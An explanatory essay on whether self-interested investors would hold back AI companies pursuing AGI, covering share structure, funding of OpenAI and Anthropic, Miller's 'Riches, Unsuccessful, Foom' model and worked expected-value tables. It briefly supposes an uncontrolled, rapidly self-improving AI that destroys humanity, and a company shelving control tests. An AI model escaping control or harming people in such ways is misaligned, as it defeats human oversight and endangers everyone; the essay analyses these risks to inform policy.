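# Whether self-interested investors restrain dangerous AI development

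## What an investor in an AI company buys

Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) raise much of their money by selling shares. Some aim to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual work, and some have warned that this work could end in catastrophe. The *International AI Safety Report*, which Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) wrote to inform governments, covers loss of control over AI systems among other risks.

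Investors would suffer from such a catastrophe along with everyone else, so their own interest might lead them to hold the companies back, though this is disputed. The dispute concerns self-interested investors, who consider only their own wealth, life and welfare when deciding what to fund. Many people also care about others and may turn down a share for that reason, so the self-interested investor is the harder case. Following the arguments about that investor requires knowing what a share gives its owner, where the money goes, and who pays when something goes wrong.

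### A claim on profit and a vote

A share is a slice of ownership in a company. According to *Stocks*, the US government's guide for new investors, owners of common stock, the ordinary kind, can vote at shareholder meetings and receive dividends, which are payments from the company's earnings. The right to dividends is in effect a claim on whatever remains after the company has paid its staff, suppliers, lenders and taxes. A young company may pay no dividends for years and reinvest everything it earns, but its shares can still be valuable because buyers expect profits later and will pay for a claim on them now.

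Shareholders vote mostly on who sits on the board of directors. Directors appoint the chief executive and approve large decisions, and shareholders rarely do either themselves. Lawyers call legal powers like these "control rights".

A company can divide profit and votes among its shareholders in different proportions. Suppose a company called Alder Dyes has 1,000 shares, each with an equal claim on profit. Ana, the founder, holds 100 shares with 100 votes each. Ben, an outside investor, holds the other 900, with one vote each. If Alder pays $100,000 in dividends, Ben gets $90,000 and Ana gets $10,000. When they elect directors, Ana casts 10,000 votes and Ben casts 900.

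So Ben has 90% of the profit and about 8% of the votes. If a simple majority decides, the 8% overstates his power, because Ana wins every vote whatever he does. Even with 49%, he couldn't change how Alder makes dye without her agreement.

Some AI companies separate voting rights from economic rights. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has share classes that carry votes but no economic rights, and another that carries a full claim on profit but ordinarily no vote (*Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement*, 2026).

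### Who receives the money

Suppose Alder needs a new vat. It creates 200 new shares and sells them to Carla for $500 each, which raises $100,000. There are now 1,200 shares, so Ben's 900 shares give him 75% of the claim on profit instead of 90%. Investors call this dilution. If Carla had instead bought 200 of Ben's existing shares, her money would have gone to Ben, and Alder would have received nothing.

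People use the word "invest" both for buying new shares from a company, which funds it, and for buying existing shares from other shareholders, which does not. Anthropic's initial public offering, its first sale of shares to the general public, included both. Anthropic (2026) reported that buyers paid $83 a share for 1,127,000,000 shares in November 2026. The company sold 1,103,351,354 of these and took in about $91.6 billion before fees. Earlier shareholders sold the other 23,648,646 for a little under $2 billion, none of which went to Anthropic. Seven technology companies, including Google, Microsoft and the chipmaker NVIDIA, separately bought about $26 billion of non-voting shares, which also brought Anthropic new money.

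Anthropic's public shares have traded on the Nasdaq since 19 November. A buyer there ordinarily pays another shareholder, so a saver who decides not to buy does not directly deprive Anthropic of money.

Investors can also influence a company indirectly, through its share price. A company that wants to sell new shares has to offer terms at least as good as buyers can get on its existing ones, so a low market price makes raising money more expensive. The return a company must offer to attract money is called its cost of capital. If investors will put money into Alder only when they expect 10% a year, a vat that would earn 8% is not worth financing. In principle, investors who shun a company can therefore make some of its projects unprofitable without speaking to its directors. The size of this effect in practice is contested.

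### Who bears the loss

Alder's vats stand upstream of a fish farm. Ana has found a cheaper process that would add $50,000 to profit but has a 1-in-50 chance of causing a spill that would do $5 million of damage to the farm. Economists compare a sure gain with a possible loss by calculating expected value, which means multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results. The expected cost of a spill is 1/50 of $5 million, or $100,000, which is twice the $50,000 gain, so anyone who owned both the dye works and the farm would turn the process down.

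Ana and Ben own only the dye works, and under limited liability shareholders can lose what they invested and no more. If the farm wins $5 million in court and Alder is worth $1 million, Ben's shares become worthless, but the farm cannot take his house. The most that the two owners can lose together is $1 million, so their expected loss is $20,000, and they come out $30,000 ahead. The farm bears the other $4 million, or $80,000 in expectation. That part is an externality, a cost or benefit of a decision that falls on people other than those who make it. (It can be a benefit: if Alder paves the road along the river, the farm's lorries use it free.)

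| | Gain from the new process | Expected loss from a spill | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alder's shareholders | $50,000 | $20,000 | +$30,000 |
| The fish farm | $0 | $80,000 | −$80,000 |
| Both together | $50,000 | $100,000 | −$50,000 |

The sums change for a diversified owner, meaning an investor that holds shares across most of the economy, such as a large pension fund. A fund that owned a tenth of Alder and a tenth of the fish farm would gain $3,000 on Alder and lose $8,000 on the fish farm. It would want Ana to keep the old process purely for the sake of its own returns. Whether it could make her do so depends on its votes.

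### Why AI developers need outside money

Investors matter here mainly because most of the leading AI companies cannot fund themselves, at least at the speed they have chosen. Training and running the most capable models takes enormous numbers of specialised chips in purpose-built data centres, and developers must commit much of the money before they know what the models will earn. Bengio and colleagues describe developers as betting that computing power will remain important, with hundreds of billions of dollars of announced investment in data centres.

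OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, spent $34 billion in 2025, according to audited accounts that Zitron obtained (*OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*, 2026). Its revenue that year was $13.07 billion (TechSpot, *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it*, 2026), so customers covered about 38% of the spending.

On 31 March 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that investors had committed $122 billion in a new funding round at a post-money valuation of $852 billion. A post-money valuation is the value the deal's price implies for the whole company, including the new money. If all the committed money arrives, the investors in this round will have bought about a seventh of OpenAI. OpenAI reported revenue of $2 billion a month at the time, so the round equaled about five years of sales at that rate.

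Part of the $122 billion committed to OpenAI is conditional. Amazon agreed to invest $50 billion, and NVIDIA and the Japanese investment group SoftBank $30 billion each, but $35 billion of Amazon's share depends on OpenAI either going public or reaching a technological milestone, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026). Those three companies account for nine-tenths of the total. The rest came from a long list of investors that includes funds affiliated with BlackRock, the University of California's investment office and, through banks, individuals, who contributed over $3 billion, or about 2.5% of the round.

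The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026) reports that OpenAI expects to pay out $45 billion more than it takes in during 2026, and $40 billion more in 2027. The 2026 shortfall is about 80% larger than the company had forecast, and OpenAI expects revenue of $35 billion that year, as Dina (2026) reported in *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’*. In a July presentation, the company put its total outflow from 2026 to 2030 at $278 billion, more than twice what it raised in its spring funding round.

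So OpenAI has gone back to investors. *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (Deutscher, 2026) reported that it was raising money again in early November. According to Dina, it was still trying to close a $20 billion round at the $1.25 trillion valuation in December and had given investors more time to decide. OpenAI can borrow, but borrowing is expensive because the major agencies have not given it a credit rating. Lenders are also outside investors, but they receive a fixed repayment instead of a share of the profit and normally have no vote.

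Other developers need the money less urgently. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) calculates from the company's filing that Anthropic took in $3.9 billion more than it spent in the first half of 2026 and had $131 billion on hand before it sold any shares to the public. It may still need new shareholders, because it had also committed to spending roughly $800 billion on computing power. Anthropic reports third-quarter revenue of $17.0 billion, and at that rate the commitments equal nearly twelve years of sales. It can meet them if revenue keeps growing very fast, if investors keep providing money, or through some mixture of the two.

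The older technology companies can draw on profits from advertising, software and cloud services, which until recently covered their spending. The usual measure is free cash flow, the cash left after a business pays for buildings and equipment. For the third quarter of 2026, 王 (2026), in *五家科技巨头财报出炉，三家自由现金流为负* ("Five tech giants report, three with negative free cash flow"), put it at about −$33.5 billion for Amazon, −$9.1 billion for Google's parent Alphabet and −$2.1 billion for Meta. Microsoft's was still positive, at $18.6 billion. Together, the four companies expect at least $720 billion in capital spending this year.

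Even after a quarter of negative free cash flow, Meta holds over $82 billion in cash and securities, as Phillips (2026) pointed out in *Meta joins Big Tech's negative free cash flow club*, so it could keep building for some time without selling another share. It still turned to investors in 2026, launching an offering of $22.5 billion of common stock alongside a separate sale of preferred shares. It is also creating a class of non-voting stock. Hoffman (2026) observed in *Meta’s new class of nonvoting stock lets Zuckerberg fund AI* that this stock lets Meta's founder, Mark Zuckerberg, raise cash without diluting his control. Phillips concluded that the AI boom depends on capital markets continuing to fund it, which seems right for the boom as a whole at its present pace but is less clear for a single rich company.

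Ben can live far from the river, but investors in an AI company can't escape a catastrophe that kills people everywhere or destroys the economy that gives their shares value. Limited liability protects an investor's house from a court judgment, but it doesn't protect the investor from the catastrophe. Why would that danger not make investors refuse to fund the company?

The economist James D. Miller argued in 2012 that a self-interested investor can ignore the futures in which AI makes money worthless, because returns would not matter in them and one investor's refusal to invest would barely change their likelihood. The opposing view is that self-interested owners have a reason to restrain a dangerous project, because their fortunes and lives are at stake, and the means to do so, because they hold the money and the votes.

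## The argument that investors ignore outcomes in which money loses its value

James Miller argued in *Some Economic Incentives Facing a Business* (2012) that a company trying to build AGI might earn trillions for its owners or might destroy the value of money, and that this mix of outcomes would push it towards choices that are bad for society. The investors in his argument are careful and know the odds of catastrophe, but they fund the company anyway. Miller retold the argument, mostly through stories, in a 2013 interview with Luke Muehlhauser, *James Miller on Unusual Incentives Facing AGI Companies*.

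### Three outcomes and an asteroid

Miller assumes, for simplicity, that a company's attempt to build AGI can end in only three ways. In the outcome he calls Riches, the company succeeds and its investors become enormously wealthy. In Unsuccessful, the company fails and its investors lose their money. In Foom, the company creates an AGI that quickly destroys the value of money.

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky used his term "foom" in a 2008 online debate with the economist Robin Hanson to mean an AI improving its own abilities very quickly. Miller thought there was a significant chance of this. An AI about as intelligent as a person would read its own code, find an improvement and test it on a copy of itself. The better copy would take over and repeat the process, and within days the result might be far more intelligent than any person. The speed matters to Miller's argument because investors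 who had several years to see that money would lose its value could sell their shares and spend the proceeds first.

Miller defines Foom as an outcome in which money loses its value, so the term covers very different futures. An AI might end scarcity, so that nobody needs money, or it might kill everyone. In a comment printed with Miller's chapter, Hanson picked out two more of the chapter's examples: new rulers who share out wealth without regard to who owned it before, and a merger of all conscious beings into a single mind. In each of these futures, someone who had a large portfolio ends up no better off than someone who had nothing.

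Miller illustrates how an investor should treat such futures with the example of an asteroid that might hit the Earth and kill everyone. He says you should be willing to bet everything you have that it will miss, since you either win the bet or have no use for the money. Suppose the chance of a hit is 90%, and a bookmaker will turn a $100 stake into $110 if the asteroid misses. The bet has an expected value of $11, while keeping the $100 has an expected value of only $10, because that money is also worthless after a hit. The bet is the better choice whenever the chance of a hit is below 100%.

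Miller argues that shares in a company headed for either Riches or Foom are the same kind of bet, because either the shares pay off or no other investment would have helped the investor.

### The "evil" plan

Miller then imagines himself as a founder who wants to build an AGI that people can control. Under his original research plan, failure would have no significant effect on the world. Investors prefer other shares because they think success is too unlikely. So he draws up an "evil alternative" with the same chance of Riches, but in which failing to build a controllable AGI means creating an unfriendly one that destroys humanity. He can then truthfully tell investors that other companies' shares are very unlikely to do better than his.

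Algebra shows why this works. Let pR, pU and pF be the probabilities of Riches, Unsuccessful and Foom, which add up to 1. A dollar invested in the company becomes R dollars after Riches and nothing after Unsuccessful. A dollar invested in other assets becomes m dollars in either case. Both investments are worthless after Foom. The investor is risk-neutral, meaning they care only about expected value, and takes the three probabilities as given, believing that one refusal to invest would hardly change them.

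Counting only money that the investor can use, a dollar in the company has an expected value of pR × R, and a dollar in other assets has an expected value of (1 − pF) × m. The investor should buy the shares if the company's figure is larger. Dividing both by (1 − pF) gives a rule:

pR × R / (1 − pF) > m

The left side is the expected return on the shares in those futures where money keeps its value.

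Miller gave no figures in the interview, so these are only illustrative. Suppose Riches pays 15 times the original investment and other assets return 1.1 times. Plan A, the harmless one, has a 5% chance of Riches and a 95% chance of Unsuccessful. Plan B, the evil one, has the same 5% chance of Riches, a 5% chance of Unsuccessful and a 90% chance of Foom. The table also includes three plans in between.

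| | Riches | Unsuccessful | Foom | Return where money keeps its value | Do investors buy? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | 5% | 95% | 0% | 0.75 | No |
| | 5% | 75% | 20% | 0.94 | No |
| | 5% | 63% | 32% | 1.10 | Just |
| | 5% | 45% | 50% | 1.50 | Yes |
| Plan B | 5% | 5% | 90% | 7.50 | Yes |

Investors refuse Plan A, which returns 75 cents on the dollar, but fund Plan B, which returns $7.50. They switch from refusing to funding when the chance of Foom reaches about 32%, even though the company is no more likely to succeed than it was at the start.

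Danger alone doesn't attract investors. Since 1 − pF equals pR + pU, the return depends only on how likely Riches is compared with Unsuccessful. Suppose Foom replaced half of Plan A's successes and half of its failures, leaving a 2.5% chance of Riches, 47.5% of Unsuccessful and 50% of Foom. The return would still be 0.75, and investors would still refuse. Plan B attracts them because its catastrophes replace failures, the outcomes in which they would have wished they had bought something else.

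A company could drift towards Plan B, even though none would openly propose it to investors. For example, a developer might test each new system before switching it on and shelve any that it can't control. When a system fails the test, the company has nothing to sell and its investors lose their money. If the company drops the test, some of those losses become catastrophes instead. In Miller's model, investors don't mind this change, and they would object to paying for the test.

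Miller uses the rule only to compare the company's shares with other investments, not with spending. Under Plan B, a dollar in the company has an expected value of 75 cents and a dollar in other assets has an expected value of 11 cents, but a dollar spent today is worth a dollar. Someone who believed those odds and had things they wanted to buy would do best to own neither. The argument is stronger for those who have to keep money invested anyway, such as pension funds, which can't spend their members' savings on consumption, and billionaires, who can consume only a limited amount.

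Most real investors are also risk-averse. Even if money keeps its value, investors in Plan B have a one-in-two chance of losing everything they put in, so they would invest only some of their savings. This reduces each investor's stake but doesn't lead any of them to take the catastrophe into account.

### Why there has to be a chance of profit

If pR is zero, the left side of the rule is zero, whatever the chance of Foom. Miller's investors would therefore put no money into a project that could end only in failure or extinction, or into one that was certain to create a utopia and give it away.

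For the same reason, a wonderful Foom earns investors no more than a fatal one. If Plan B's 90% chance of extinction were instead a 90% chance of an AGI that ends disease and want for everyone, the return on the shares would still be 7.5. The investors would much rather live in that world, but people who never bought a share would enjoy it just as much, so it gives nobody a reason to buy one. Miller remarks in a footnote that small investors who tried to make utopia a little more likely with their money would in effect be accepting Pascal's Wager, the argument that a tiny chance of an infinite reward justifies any finite sacrifice.

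Miller concluded from this that a company seeking AGI might deliberately make its software incompatible with a friendly-AGI framework, a design that keeps an AGI's goals good for people as it becomes more capable. It isn't obvious why investors would want that, since a safe product should be easier to sell.

Another of the chapter's footnotes suggests an answer. Miller allows that a company might adopt such a framework if it makes failure less likely but doesn't guarantee a good result when the company creates a Foom on purpose. Miller doesn't explain the second condition, but presumably investors worry that the people running the company might create a utopia if they knew they could do it safely, and that investors would then never receive their profit.

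Suppose a company has a 10% chance of building AGI and a 90% chance of failing harmlessly. If success always leads to Riches, which pays investors 15 times their money, the expected return is 1.5 times and investors fund the company. If the company then gets a framework that makes utopia safe to create, and its leaders would be as likely to choose utopia as profit, the chance of Riches falls to 5% and a good Foom takes the other 5%. Investors ignore the Foom because money would lose its value, so their expected return drops to about 0.79 times and they refuse to invest. The company could regain their funding by building software too dangerous for anyone to set loose, because its leaders would then have to settle for selling it.

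So investors in the model object to safety only when it gives the company a better option than making money. They would welcome a framework that just made the AGI more likely to work, because that would raise the chance of Riches.

Hanson thought Miller's assumptions extreme and unlikely, but he accepted the logic. In his summary, a company's share price estimates what the shares will return if money still has value, whereas people care about what happens in either case. If the company announced a switch from Plan A to Plan B, its shares would become worth ten times as much to a risk-neutral investor, which is a very misleading signal about whether the switch was a good idea.

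### Whether money would lose its value

Extinction would certainly make savings useless. Some of the people building AI have suggested that a good outcome would too, but that is much less clear.

Heise's *Investments are donations* reported that OpenAI's website warned investors that they could lose everything and should regard their money as a donation. OpenAI explained that it was hard to predict what role money would play after AGI. NDTV's *Would AGI Make Money Obsolete?* mentioned this warning alongside a funding round, led by SoftBank, that valued the company at $300 billion.

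Miller would expect investors to read such a warning and buy anyway. But investors who took it for legal boilerplate would also buy, so the funding round doesn't show that anyone reasoned as he describes. The warning also doesn't show that OpenAI expected money to disappear. Companies have good reason to publish alarming statements about risk, which make it harder for disappointed investors to sue.

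By November 2026 the warning had gone from OpenAI's website page about its structure. In OpenAI's *Our structure*, the company now describes all its shareholders as owning the same traditional stock, which grows in value with its success. The nonprofit that controls OpenAI also holds a warrant, which is a right to receive more shares later. It pays out substantially if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. Somebody evidently thought it worth negotiating over what shares would be worth around 2040. (Miller could reply that a warrant, like a share, only has to be worth something in the futures where money survives.)

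Elon Musk, whose companies also develop AI, predicted more firmly in July 2026 that money won't matter in 2036, because AI and automation will have produced unmatched abundance (Ramesh, 2026, *"Money won't matter in 2036" Elon Musk predicts*).

Abundance alone wouldn't be enough for Miller's argument. Robots could make food, clothes and medicine almost free, but there would still be many things that not everyone could have, such as a flat overlooking a particular park. As long as people compete for such things, they will need some way to decide who gets them, and people who already have money are likely to do better than those who don't.

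*Capital in the 22nd Century*, a December 2025 essay by the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, argues that wealth would matter far more after full automation than it does now. In their account, capital (machines, buildings, software) currently depends on workers. Two people with two hammers get little use from a third, so as the rich accumulate capital, each extra unit earns less and wages rise. As a result, owners of capital in developed countries have historically received only 20% to 40% of national income.

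Once robots can do all the work, an extra robot is useful without an extra worker, so the share of income that goes to owners climbs towards 100%. Unless governments tax capital heavily, Trammell expects almost everything to end up belonging to the people who were richest at the time of the change, or to their heirs, and especially to those among them who save the most. The kind of asset they own would also matter. He expects company shares to become more productive, especially shares in start-ups built around AI, whereas an ordinary house contributes nothing to an automated economy.

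If Trammell is right, Miller's investors would prefer a good AGI to a fatal one, because the good one can pay them. Suppose a safer plan has the same 5% chance as Plan B of ending Unsuccessful, but a 95% chance of an AGI that goes well and pays 15 times the investment. Its expected return is 14.25 times the investment, against 7.5 for Plan B. Investors would take either plan over ordinary shares, but they would pay more for the safer one, which gives a founder looking for money a reason to offer it.

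Other assets might also do well in Trammell's world, which makes investing in any AI company harder to justify. Plan B beats a fund that holds every listed company only if the fund returns less than 7.5 times the amount invested in the futures where money keeps its value.

A self-interested investor choosing between assets still gives no weight to futures in which humanity goes extinct, because no portfolio would be of use to them after they die. These points only change which futures the extinction replaces.

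Chen (2026) models a case like this in *Hedging the Singularity*, most of which AI agents wrote from Chen's outline. In the model, there is a 1% chance each year of a leap in AI that raises total output by half but halves ordinary households' share of it, so they consume a quarter less. AI companies' dividends grow fastest in that event. Households therefore buy AI shares as insurance against becoming poorer, and bid them up to 26.5 times their yearly dividends, compared with 13.3 times for other shares.

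Chen then supposes that one leap in five kills everyone. AI shares fall to 20.5 times dividends and other shares to 12.0. Here extinction does make AI shares less attractive, because it replaces futures in which they would have paid off. But the effect is modest, since AI shares still cost 1.7 times as much as other shares relative to dividends, compared with twice as much when there is no danger.

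People disagree about how much of the gain would go to owners of capital. In June 2026, Patel asked Trammell and Alex Imas, director of AGI economics at Google DeepMind, about this. Imas thought people might keep paying for work because a human does it, as when a doctor delivers a diagnosis in person. In one of his experiments, buyers using real money valued a one-off art print much more highly when a person had made it than when an AI had.

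Trammell agreed that the owners' share could fall if people got their fill of automated goods quickly enough and spent the rest of their income on each other. But his central prediction was the opposite, because people have kept inventing new things to buy. A Mongolian of the distant past, not foreseeing those inventions, might have expected richer descendants to run out of uses for horses and yurts and spend everything on singers. In either case people still pay for things, so money keeps its value, and the economists disagree about who ends up with it.

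A possibility between Musk's and Trammell's is that money survives but most of what investors now own loses its value. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, told his hedge fund's investors in November 2026 that superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, could destroy $500 trillion of wealth. He expects asteroid mining to make gold plentiful and robots to make buildings cheap, according to *Former OpenAI Researcher Says Superintelligent AI Is About to Make Gold Worthless* (Landymore, 2026). He doesn't seem to expect money itself to lose its value, since he reportedly plans to save up and buy galaxies.

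His record as a forecaster is mixed at best, since the fund had lost 65% in the third quarter after betting heavily on AI shares. But his scenario is useful for testing the rule because it lowers m. If other assets returned 0.5 instead of 1.1, investors would buy into even Plan A, which carries no risk of Foom. A self-interested investor could therefore have a strong motive to fund AGI without considering whether money will lose its value.

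Governments could also take the gains. A tax that fell equally on every kind of investment would reduce R and m together and leave the choice between them unchanged. A tax on AI profits alone would lower R, making AI companies harder to fund. Confiscating all wealth and sharing it out equally would count as a Foom in Miller's sense, even if nobody died and the currency worked as before.

### Whether the owners of an AGI company would profit

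The rule also depends on R, and estimates of it vary enormously. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History* quotes the journalist Garrison Lovely, who cites the economist Anton Korinek's estimate that AGI would be worth between $1.25 quadrillion and $71 quadrillion to the whole world. Using Korinek's assumption about OpenAI's share, Lovely arrived at $30.9 trillion for the company. That is about 36 times the $852 billion valuation at which investors bought in during the spring of 2026, before allowing for any dilution. Lovely also noted that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said a company that succeeded might capture all the future value in the part of the universe that people could ever reach.

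OpenAI's investors could not always have collected that much, because the company used to cap their returns, at 100 times their investment for the earliest backers. *Four predictions about OpenAI's plans to retain nonprofit* quotes the letter in which Altman announced the change to ordinary stock. He wrote that the cap had made sense when one AGI project looked likely to dominate, but not in a world with many great AGI companies. Dropping the cap allows R to go higher, though the presence of many such companies is also a reason to expect R to be lower.

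If several companies have AGI, they may end up selling much the same product, because they buy similar chips and train on similar data. AI systems that improve themselves might also find the same improvements at every company. Customers who couldn't tell the products apart would choose the cheapest, and the price would fall to roughly what it costs to run the systems. The companies would then make little profit even if everyone needed their products, just as few people get rich growing wheat. The gains from AGI would go to its customers and to the owners of whatever stayed scarce, such as land or electricity.

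Competition might not eliminate all profit. A company could still profit from data about its own users that no rival can get, and even a few months' lead might be worth a great deal if nobody else had AGI.

Low profits would deter investors from the "evil" plan as well as the harmless one. If Riches paid only twice the original investment, Plan B's return would be 1.0, and investors would prefer other assets, which return 1.1. They will fund Plan B only if Riches pays more than 2.2 times the investment, even though 90% of the plan's possible futures don't count against it.

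Anthropic's results show that a leading developer can make money for now. In October 2026, Mowshowitz reviewed the company's filing and gave its adjusted operating margin for the third quarter, roughly the share of revenue left after running costs, as 11%. Revenue had grown 45% in three months, which he considered disappointing. He also thought Anthropic's business plan centered on recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better AI, and noted the company's claim that it would lose to its rivals without it. But self-improvement could also make all companies' products alike, so Anthropic's shareholders need the company to achieve it and then stay ahead once rivals have it too.

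## The argument that one investor's refusal barely changes the risk

In their interview, Muehlhauser asked Miller why anyone would fund an AGI project that they fear will destroy their savings or kill them. A company can't build AGI without money, so investors can stop the project if enough of them keep their money and encourage others to do the same. Refusing to bet on an asteroid, by contrast, does nothing to the asteroid.

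### The mithril mine

Miller answered with a story that borrows from J. R. R. Tolkien. A mine probably contains mithril, an extremely valuable metal, but digging might wake a Balrog, a monster that would destroy civilisation. Miller asks you to help pay for the dig. When you bring up the Balrog, he replies that he'll probably find the money anyway, perhaps from one of the many people who don't believe in Balrogs. Even if nobody replaces your contribution, he'll almost certainly have enough, because he is asking lots of people. And if you somehow stop him, another miner will dig there eventually, or a country that wants mithril for its army will. He concludes that you'll have to live with the danger whether or not you contribute, so you might as well own some of the mithril.

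Miller concludes that self-interested investors should ask how much their own money changes the likelihood that a company will destroy mankind, not how high that likelihood is. Their marginal effect on risk is the probability of catastrophe if they fund the company minus the probability if they don't. He thinks this effect is zero or tiny for most investors, because someone else would invest in their place, the company probably doesn't need their money, and another company would pursue AGI if this one didn't.

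Any one of these claims would defeat Muehlhauser's objection if it were completely true, so defending the objection requires weakening all three. Whether other money replaces what an investor withholds is an empirical question. The claim that someone else would build AGI eventually is easier to weaken, because "eventually" might be a long time. If closing the mine keeps the Balrog asleep for ten years, a selfish person gets ten more years of life, which they would value a great deal.

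The story also treats all miners as equally likely to wake the Balrog. If some dig more carefully than others, the risk depends on who gets there first. Backing a careful miner could then make the catastrophe less likely, which would give a selfish investor a reason besides profit to pay for the dig.

### Externality and coordination

Miller's investors care only about themselves. AI Impacts' *Incentives to create AI systems known to pose extinction risks* (2022), whose primary author is Katja Grace, gives two separate arguments that people with ordinary values, including those who care unusually strongly about humanity's future, could also help bring about human extinction.

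One problem is an externality, since most of the harm from extinction falls on other people. In Grace's example, a person must either deploy the largest AI model yet or try to call the project off. They think there is a 1% chance that the model is large enough to threaten humanity's existence. They value humanity's future a lot, but less than ten times as much as their career, and calling off the project would be a huge setback. The 1% chance therefore counts for less than a tenth of a career to them, so they deploy. If stopping the project would end their career, they would have to value humanity's future at more than 100 careers to do it.

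The other reason is a coordination problem. If each of many people deciding whether to use a dangerous AI system expects the others to use it enough to destroy humanity, then holding back achieves nothing. Even someone who would refuse as the sole decision-maker then has a reason to use it.

These two problems need different solutions. A binding agreement among all the users would solve the coordination problem, because each could hold back knowing that the others would too. It wouldn't necessarily help with the person worried about their career, who would deploy the model even if the decision were entirely theirs.

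A self-interested investor has reason to avoid their own death, but the deaths of eight billion other people are an externality to them. How much this self-interest protects everyone else depends on when the catastrophe comes. Miller's Foom happens within days, while the investor is still alive. Grace thinks that in many scenarios the catastrophe would come decades after the decisions that caused it, so a selfish 75-year-old could collect the profits and expect to die of other causes first.

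### How much influence an investor would need

Plan B, which has a 90% chance of extinction, can show how small an investor's influence must be for Miller's argument to work. Let q be the probability that the project stops if this investor refuses to fund it. Neither Miller nor Grace makes this kind of calculation, and the numbers are only illustrative.

A dollar in Plan B has an expected value of 75 cents, as before. An investor who refuses puts the dollar into other assets, which return 1.1 times the investment wherever money keeps its value. Money certainly keeps its value if the project stops, and has a 10% chance of doing so if the project continues. The expected value of refusing is therefore:

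1.1 × (q + 0.1 × (1 − q)) = 1.1 × (0.1 + 0.9q)

When q is zero, this comes to 11 cents, so the investor funds Plan B. When q is 1, it comes to $1.10. A pivotal investor, meaning one whose refusal would stop the project, therefore rejects Plan B for financial reasons, even without considering their own survival.

But most investors do want to stay alive. L is the dollar value they put on their life and their other assets, all of which they lose if the project kills everyone. Refusing saves L with probability 0.9q. According to Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, US government agencies value a life at about $10 million when they write safety rules. If L is $10 million and the investor has $10,000 to invest, funding Plan B is worth $7,500, and refusing is worth $1,100 plus about $9 million times q. The two are equal when q is about 1 in 1,400.

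At that point, funding the project adds about 1 in 1,600 to the investor's own chance of dying, in exchange for an expected $6,400. The answer changes with the details:

| Case | The investor refuses only if the chance of stopping the project is above |
|---|---|
| Plan B, counting only money | 65% |
| Plan B, $10,000 invested, L = $10 million | 1 in 1,400 |
| The same, but refusing only delays extinction by ten years | 1 in 350 |
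| The same as the second case, but with $1 million invested | 1 in 16 |
| A 10% chance each of Riches and Foom, $10,000 invested, L = $10 million | 1 in 200 |

(The case with the delay spreads the $10 million evenly over 40 remaining years, so ten years are worth $2.5 million.)

An investor has less reason to refuse to fund a safer project, because stopping it would reduce the danger to them by less. An investor with more money at stake also needs more influence over whether the project goes ahead before refusing makes sense, assuming they value their life the same.

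An ordinary investor has far less than a 1 in 1,400 chance of determining whether a company goes ahead. Suppose a company has raised $122 billion, as OpenAI did in commitments in the spring of 2026, and that the minimum it needs to go ahead is equally likely to be any amount between zero and $122 billion. The chance that a particular $10,000 is decisive is then about 1 in 12 million. That is nearly 9,000 times too small to change the investor's decision, even if nobody replaces the money and no other company is working on AGI.

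Miller's conclusion is very secure for small investors but wrong for pivotal ones, and the cases in between are harder to judge. A refusal by Amazon, NVIDIA or SoftBank, the largest investors in OpenAI's round, would have been much more likely to matter than a small investor's.

### What investors would choose together

Suppose a million people each put $10,000 into Plan B. The table shows what each can expect, valuing their life and other assets at $10 million.

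| | Expected value for one investor |
|---|---|
| Everyone funds Plan B | $1,007,500 |
| This investor refuses and the rest fund it | $1,001,100 |
| Everyone refuses | $10,011,000 |

If the others are funding the project, each investor is $6,400 better off joining them than refusing. But when they all invest, each is about $9 million worse off than if they had all refused, even though none of them has misjudged the odds or the value of their own life.

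In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the economist Charles Jones (2023) estimates how much danger people would accept if they decided together. He considers an AI that would raise economic growth from 2% to 10% a year but might first kill everyone, and calculates the highest risk of extinction at which a planner who adds up everyone's welfare would still find it worth using. A selfish person who discounted the future by 1% a year would choose the same limit, because everyone in the model is alike and shares equally in the gains.

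The answer depends mainly on risk aversion, which economists often write as γ (gamma). It measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as a person consumes more. When γ is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to a person's wellbeing. When γ is 2 or 3, the benefits shrink so fast that wellbeing can't rise above a fixed ceiling, however much the person consumes.

| Risk aversion (γ) | 10% growth | 10% growth and half the death rate | Immediate infinite consumption |
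|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% |

People with a γ of 2 or 3 would risk little for money, even an unlimited amount. They would risk much more for an AI that also halved the death rate, doubling life expectancy from 100 years to 200, because they would be trading one chance of dying against another. The acceptable risks in those two rows are still far below Plan B's 90% chance of extinction.

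Jones also points out that richer people should be more cautious, since they have less use for additional money and more to lose by dying. Large shareholders are mostly rich, so if they decided jointly, and only for themselves, they should accept less danger than an average person would. But in slides from August 2025, Jones raised the possibility that entrepreneurs are not very risk-averse, in which case the people running AI companies would belong nearer the top row.

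Jones's later paper on spending assumes that someone will develop advanced AI and asks how much people should pay to make it safer. If a life is worth $10 million, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000, which is more than a year of US economic output per person. Jones ran 10 million simulations with different assumptions about how likely AI is to kill everyone (between 0% and 2%), how much of that risk money could remove, and how soon the danger would arrive. He gave no weight to future generations. In 65% of the simulations, it was best to spend at least 1% of GDP every year, and the average was 8.1%. In a third of them, the best amount was zero, because the danger was very small or spending did little to reduce it.

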